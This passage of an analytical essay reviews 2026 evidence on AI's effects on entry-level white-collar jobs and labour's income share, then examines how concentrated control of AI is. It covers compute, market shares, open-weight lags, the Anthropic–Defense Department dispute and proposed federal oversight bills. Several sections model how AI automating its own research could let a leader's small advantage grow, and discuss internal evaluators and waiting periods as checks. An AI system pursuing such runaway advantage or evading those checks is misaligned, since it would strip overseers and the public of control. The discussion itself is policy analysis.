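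Fairlie and Wu's choice of comparisons could also hide an effect of AI. They compared 2026 with the four years before it, which would make 2026 look normal if AI had already reduced hiring in 2024 and 2025. They also used young people without degrees as a comparison group, but the payroll data suggest that AI-exposed jobs such as receptionist and bookkeeping clerk have become scarcer too, so AI may be hurting both groups.

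The Yale lab's measure covers all workers, so a change among the young barely affects it. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and 57% of them began in exposed occupations. An 11% fall in employment among that 57% removes only about 0.6% of all jobs. The Yale analysis is therefore strong evidence against mass displacement, but it has little bearing on whether it has become harder to start a career.

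All of these studies are limited by how little researchers know about employers' use of AI. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* explains that researchers usually rank occupations by how likely AI is to affect them and then compare trends, but rarely know which employers use AI or for what. Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing states. They found that employment of young workers in exposed occupations fell most, by about 19%, in the states where people use Claude most. But those states may also have more of the technology firms that hired too many people during the pandemic.

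### The missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two groups that study work, estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if growth had continued as it did from 2005 to 2019. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that there were about 31.9 million such jobs instead of 33.4 million. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers thought that employers had never hired the missing workers.

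The fall of 700,000 was observed, but the figure of 1.5 million depends on the assumed trend. If white-collar employment would in any case have grown 0.3 percentage points a year more slowly than before the pandemic, nearly half the gap would disappear. Slower growth is plausible because the population is ageing and immigration has dropped.

The researchers name two other possible causes, higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. Both fit a decline that began in 2023, when few firms were using AI for much of their work. By 2026 they fit less well, because interest rates had been falling for some time and firms had had three years to shed surplus staff.

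Job adverts offer more direct evidence about AI's effects. In industries that use AI widely, the share of adverts for entry-level positions was 3% to 8% below its 2021–26 average in the year to June 2026. Across the whole economy, the share had hardly changed. This matches the payroll evidence on young workers, but the fall is far smaller than a loss of half of all entry-level jobs.

### Employee pay below half of national income

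Another figure from late 2026 seemed to fit the warnings about labour's share of income. In December, the International Business Times article *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* reported that employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter. Gross domestic income is everything that people and firms earn from producing goods and services. 2026 was on course to be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929.

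This measure leaves out what self-employed people earn from their work, which is probably the main reason it is lower than the labour share of about 60% that many economists use. Employees received about 58% in 1970 and about 53% in 2019, so more than half of the decline since 1970 came before the pandemic. Economists have blamed the earlier decline on automation, imports, weaker unions and the growing power of large firms, but they still disagree about how much each contributed.

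If AI were responsible for all 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs, and each would have paid $130,000 including benefits, the lost pay would be $195 billion, or about 0.6% of a national income of roughly $33 trillion. On these assumptions, AI replacing workers would account for less than a fifth of the fall since 2019. This rough estimate leaves out any effect on the pay of people who kept their jobs, but the ADP data show little sign of such an effect on base pay.

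AI can also lower employees' share of gross domestic income without replacing anyone. If employees earn 50 out of 100 and AI companies and their suppliers then add 2 in profits, employees still earn 50, but out of 102, so their share drops to 49%. Investment in data centres also lowers the share, because gross domestic income includes the money that firms set aside to replace worn-out equipment, and AI chips need replacing every few years. So AI probably explains more of the recent fall through profits and investment than through lost jobs. That still matters for the concentration of power, because the extra income goes to the owners of a few companies.

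### Scenarios and forecasts

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) modelled how different rates of AI progress would affect the American economy by 2030. Anthropic's research institute published the paper, and McCrory is one of its five authors. In their model, AI takes over some tasks in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) but does not affect other occupations at first. Displaced cognitive workers have to look for jobs in those other occupations, and unemployment rises because a software engineer cannot quickly become an electrician.

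| Scenario | Output in 2030 compared with no AI | Jobs in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% higher | Unemployment 0.1 points higher |
| Substantial | 8.3% higher | Cognitive employment 4% lower |
| Extreme | 32% higher | Nearly one in five cognitive workers unemployed |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and the economy grows by 15% a year. The labour share drops from 60% to 45%. Cognitive workers' wages are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, while other wages are 34% higher, because the model leaves out robots that could take over manual work. It also leaves out the possibility that unemployed people spend less, causing others to lose their jobs, which "The Triple Revolution" warned about.

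Cognitive occupations employ roughly 60% of American workers, so unemployment of nearly one in five among them would amount to about 11% of the whole workforce. Only the extreme scenario of the three reaches the range Amodei gave. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They also surveyed 10,980 American adults about AI's progress, and the median answers led to results close to the substantial scenario.

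Almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027. Korinek and colleagues therefore think the 2026 figures, which show little disruption, are compatible with either a small effect or the start of a very large one. This means today's unemployment rate is not a good reason for reassurance, and it isn't evidence for the extreme scenario either.

In March 2026, Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute published forecasts from economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, people with a good forecasting record, and members of the public. The median respondent in each group expected substantial progress in AI by 2030 but only a small fall in the labour force participation rate, much of which an ageing population would cause anyway. In the survey's rapid scenario, where AI outperforms people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, economists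 expected participation to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and attributed about half of the fall, or some 10 million jobs, to AI.

Even in the rapid scenario, these economists expected about as many jobs to be lost over 25 years as Amodei thought possible in five. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed more about what capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive. Better measurements of AI's abilities will therefore not settle the argument.

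In July 2026, the same month McCrory reported no significant impact, more than 200 economists and researchers signed a statement titled "We Must Act Now". The two are compatible, because governments would need years to prepare for changes that arrive after 2027. The signatures show how many experts are worried, but they add no evidence about jobs.

### What would confirm or refute Amodei's forecast

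Amodei said "could", and he did not define an entry-level white-collar job, though the definition makes a large difference. Suppose that a quarter of white-collar jobs are entry-level and that AI removes half of those. With the Burning Glass count of 31.9 million white-collar jobs, about 4 million jobs would disappear. If none of the people affected found other work, unemployment would rise from 4% to a little over 6%. With the broader group of cognitive occupations, which employ nearly 100 million people, the same assumptions give about 12 million lost jobs and unemployment of about 11%. On the narrower definition, unemployment would reach Amodei's figure only if AI also displaced many experienced workers.

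The gap for young workers in exposed occupations is the closest existing measure of the first half of his forecast. It widened by 4 percentage points in the eleven months to June 2026. At that pace it would reach about 36% by May 2030, so it would have to widen faster to reach 50% by then. A gap of 50% or more in both government and ADP data would confirm this part of the forecast, provided that the employers who used AI most had also cut their hiring most. A gap that stayed below about 25% would refute it.

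For the second half of Amodei's prediction to come true, unemployment would have to reach 10%. That would not be enough on its own, since unemployment also reached 10% in 2009 after a financial crisis and in 2020 during the pandemic. High unemployment in exposed occupations while the economy is growing quickly would point to AI, because an ordinary recession doesn't produce that combination. If unemployment is below 6% in May 2030, and people in their prime working years have not left the labour force in large numbers, Amodei was wrong about this part.

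Two predictions can be checked in the summer of 2027. McCrory wrote in July 2026 that he did not expect AI to noticeably raise unemployment within a year. Amodei said in 2025 that companies would move from using AI to help workers to using it to replace them, possibly within two years.

If the forecast fails, that would count against the claim that displacement follows from capability, but only if AI could do the work by 2030 and employers kept hiring people anyway.

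Half of the entry-level office jobs could also disappear while most young people find work elsewhere for less pay. They would lose income and a route into well-paid careers, but employers would still need them. For this reason, Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, wants governments to aim for full employment before cash payments. Irwin and Brown quote him as writing that "tighter job markets give workers options", including the option of demanding better pay.

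## 2026: how concentrated control of AI is now

If a growing share of income goes to the owners of AI companies, it matters how many companies there are and how easily others can catch up. A few organisations already dominate AI by some measures but face close competition by others.

### Few developers, close rivals

In November 2026, the three highest-ranked models on the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, came from three American companies. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Neon third. Another Google model had taken first place on 28 October and lost it within three weeks.

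Control of computing power is also concentrated. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that companies' share of the computing power in large AI clusters rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, as universities and government laboratories fell behind. The United States had about 75% of the total and China 15%. These shares are rough because the data covered only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity. The largest cluster, xAI's Colossus, had about $7 billion of hardware, more than most organisations could spend.

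The leading developers are also less independent of one another than they look. Microsoft owns a large part of OpenAI, and Google has invested in Anthropic while competing with it.

To measure how concentrated a market is, economists often square each seller's percentage share and add up the results. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. The American competition authorities' 2023 guidelines treat a score above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The investment firm Menlo Ventures, which owns shares in Anthropic, estimated how businesses divided their spending on language models:

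| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 27% |
| Anthropic | 12% | 40% |
| Google | 7% | 21% |
| Sum of the three squares | 2,693 | 2,770 |

The score hardly changed, but the leader lost almost half its share in two years. A company that can lose customers this quickly has less power than the score suggests. Later figures are hard to compare. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in late November 2026, but that figure does not include the full value of sales through partners, while Anthropic's figures do.

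### Open-weight and unreleased models

Open-weight models are the best evidence of competition, because their makers cannot take them back once people have downloaded them. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI put the gap between open-weight and closed models at six to seven months. However, running a downloaded model still requires chips, and few people could run thousands of copies at once.

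These comparisons leave out models that developers have not released. Google's model led the index in October while only selected users had access to it. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first and withheld the details. For a time, two companies and one government knew of weaknesses that nobody else had equally good tools to look for. The fact that both companies found such weaknesses suggests that their unreleased models are close in capability too.

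Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many months unreleased models are ahead of released ones. If a developer used a model internally for three months before releasing it, an open-weight model three months behind the public frontier would be six months behind the developer's internal models.

### Why a small lead could grow

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. The world's human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI has been improving much faster. By the estimates they cite, the computation in the largest training runs grew about 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms made each unit of it about 3 times as effective. Better ways of using a trained model added another factor of 3:

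4.5 × 3 × 3 ≈ 40

Models improved as if developers' computing power had grown about 40-fold each year. Once AI can replace human researchers, total research effort would start to grow at a rate closer to AI's.

Fast progress does not in itself favour the leader, because rivals improve too. A lead grows if progress speeds up as AI takes over the work of improving AI. Suppose each doubling of capability takes half as long as the one before, so that the doublings take six months, three months, six weeks and so on. If capability starts at 1, then after *t* years it is

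capability = 1 / (1 − *t*)

A rival follows exactly the same path three months later.

| Month | Leader | Rival | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 times |
| 6 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.5 times |
| 9 | 4 | 2 | 2 times |
| 10.5 | 8 | 2.67 | 3 times |
| 11.25 | 16 | 3.2 | 5 times |

As Kokotajlo argued, a lead of fixed length is worth more as progress speeds up. With ordinary exponential growth, if capability doubled every six months, a leader three months ahead of its rival would stay 1.4 times as capable. The formula for accelerating growth gives an infinite result after a year, so in reality a shortage of chips, slow experiments or physical limits would end the acceleration before then.

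The acceleration also might not start. Suppose that doubling AI's capability lets the same chips do research twice as fast. If the next doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, it takes three-quarters as long and progress speeds up. If it needs three times as much, it takes 1.5 times as long and progress slows down. Researchers don't know which case applies to future AI.

People still do much of the work of AI research and development, but less than they did. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of this work at the company in August 2026, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. That estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI reported that in October its agents completed without help about 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in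 March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

If AI did its part of the work instantly, research would speed up by a simple factor:

speed-up = 1 / share of the work that people still do

With AI doing 26% of the work, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. With AI doing 90%, it would go 10 times as fast, and with 99%, 100 times as fast. Most of the acceleration would therefore come when people were doing almost none of the work. A company might look only slightly ahead until shortly before its lead began to grow.

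### How rivals catch up

Rivals can learn from a leader's products through distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of doing this to American models on an industrial scale. But distillation requires access to the stronger model, so a developer that kept its best system to itself would be much harder to copy.

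Staff take ideas with them when they change employers, and in 2025 Meta recruited researchers from several competitors with very large pay offers. Hiring would spread fewer ideas if AI systems did the research and only a few employees understood the results. Theft is faster, since a thief who copied a model's weights would have the whole model at once. Anthropic postponed training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, partly to improve the security of its weights, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

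Developers also share suppliers. Nvidia sells chips to most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced processors for Nvidia and its competitors. These suppliers earn more from several thriving customers than from one. But a government can block their sales, as the United States does with exports of advanced chips to China.

All of this shortens rivals' lag behind the leader. If it cut the lag in the example from three months to six weeks, the advantage in the last row would be 3 times instead of 5. To keep control dispersed, MacAskill and Moorhouse also want policies that spread data centres and the most important parts of the chip industry across democratic countries, and that keep access to the best AI open to many parties within each country.

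### The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department

A government that builds no AI can still gain control over it by dictating the terms on which companies supply it, as the US Department of Defense tried to do in early 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), whose chronology is based on a court's opinion, reports that Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still banned the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

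In January Hegseth, the defence secretary, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave Anthropic until the 27th to accept that term. The company refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Claude removed from its systems within 180 days. OpenAI had meanwhile agreed to supply the department's classified networks.

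Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the department had used two separate legal powers. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August, finding that the supply chain risk designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026) explains that the department may still choose another supplier, but that the government may not order every federal agency to cut ties with Anthropic or forbid military contractors to do unrelated business with it.

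On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 against Anthropic in the other case, which concerned a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports the majority's view that the restrictions on Claude and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not count "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

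Lin's ruling remained in effect, so the department can exclude Claude from its own systems but cannot impose the wider boycott. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse wrote on 20 November that the court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

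The democratic argument for Hegseth's position is that voters can remove a government but not the head of Anthropic, so it is reasonable to ask why a company should decide what the army may do within the law. But "any lawful use" protects citizens only as well as the law does. Much surveillance law was written when agencies could not afford to pay people to read most of what they collected, a limit that AI removes.

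Anthropic kept its restrictions, and the department replaced it with a more willing supplier. One company's refusal does little to constrain a state unless competitors insist on the same limits or the law imposes them on every company.

The government has also restricted who else may use Anthropic's models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, citing national security concerns it did not define, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Yet the same article mentions a report that Anthropic engineers were working inside the National Security Agency on offensive cyber operations.

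### Plans to slow the leaders down

In September, Amodei called on the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to improve AI more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six companies later signed a voluntary agreement with the White House, promising internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards.

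On 30 November Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He still considered a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. As Stanton describes the plan, developers would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally. They would submit the model to mandatory testing and give independent evaluators inside the company roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use.

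The plan would also require a developer that trains a much stronger model to wait before using it to help build the next one. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) puts the wait at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic already waits 14 days voluntarily. Amodei argues that a law is needed because a single company that ignored voluntary limits could endanger everyone.

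Such a wait could also stop a lead from growing. If no doubling in the earlier example could take less than three months, the leader's advantage would level off at about a factor of two. But a wait that applied only to American companies could use up their lead over Chinese ones, since 90 days is about the gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight model. Amodei would protect that lead with tighter controls on chip exports, restrictions on China's remote use of data centres, better security and action against distillation.

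*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills that members of Congress had put forward by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who tests the models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
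| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | The government can limit how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one with a Republican backer. It would make developers liable when their models harm other people through actions that nobody intended. The commerce secretary would almost immediately gain emergency powers to halt a model, but most other provisions would start only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the Act's biggest problem.

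Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and a spokesperson for their Senate leader has called AI a top priority. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expected the administration to veto whatever they passed.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, criticized Amodei's November plan as regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules for their own industry to suit themselves. Days later, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked for strict limits on the same day. People worried about the risks may take these requests as a sign of how serious the risks are, but people worried about competition may see three leading companies agreeing on rules for everyone else.

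Regulation can help large companies even if nobody intends it to. If compliance cost every developer $50 million a year, OpenAI would pay about 0.1% of its revenue, and a start-up with revenue of $100 million would pay half of it. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by applying the rules only to the most capable models. A limit on the speed of progress is harder to make neutral, because it could prevent a company in fourth place from overtaking the leaders.

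Some people who distrust Amodei support regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with him that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objected to giving so much influence to the head of the company that was winning the race and preparing to go public. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, also wanted rules but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design them. Both objected to who writes the law, and Congress could address that by passing a stricter law than the companies asked for.

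Some details of the November plan weigh against the charge of capture. Amodei wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and said that obeying it should not protect companies from lawsuits. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz, who had attacked Anthropic's draft bill in October, strongly agreed with both points. But he also argued that Anthropic, by competing to lead the field, pushes others to build superintelligence faster.

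Apart from the risk of capture by companies, a government might abuse the power to block models. The measures against Anthropic in early 2026 threatened its business with federal agencies and military contractors, but the company could still sell Claude to everyone else. A president who also controlled a licensing agency could threaten to keep its next model off the market. Amodei proposed a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Courts could help enforce that process, but Judge Lin's final ruling came almost six months after the designation, about twice as long as open-weight models take to catch up with the best closed ones.

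### The case for spreading AI widely

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave the fullest argument against tight control in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to resemble electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades because organisations had to restructure before they could use them well. They treat progress in AI methods, product development and adoption as separate processes that move at different speeds. They think people can stay in control of AI, and that how much power people give it matters more than how intelligent it is.

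Narayanan and Kapoor compare licensing and restrictions on open models to nuclear non-proliferation, which tries to limit how many actors have a dangerous technology. They think this approach would fail with AI because the necessary knowledge is already widespread and the cost of training a model of given ability keeps falling. Enforcing it would require intrusive surveillance. The restrictions would also give a few companies more power and leave everyone dependent on their models, which would become single points of failure.

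Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means making society better able to prevent, withstand and recover from harm, whoever has the technology. Email filters, for example, can stop fraudulent messages even if criminals have a model that writes them well. They also support incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more research on defences.

AI's abilities have advanced faster since 2025 than this view might suggest, but that does not refute its main claim, which is about adoption and fits well with the small effects on total employment so far. The prediction that bottlenecks will prevent a sudden acceleration is less secure now that agents can complete nearly half of OpenAI's shorter research tasks without help.

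Resilience works best when defenders have time to act. In cybersecurity, the gap of six to seven months between closed and downloadable models lets software companies use the best closed models to find and repair flaws in their software before attackers can download equally good ones. Resilience works less well against a new biological weapon, because a vaccine usually takes longer to develop and distribute than a software update.

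Spreading existing models would not be enough if a lead grew quickly, because rivals and defenders would have only the weaker systems the leader had already released. The SAFE AI Act's government evaluators could at least see the unreleased systems. But if they reported only to the executive branch, the president would know things that Congress and the courts did not.
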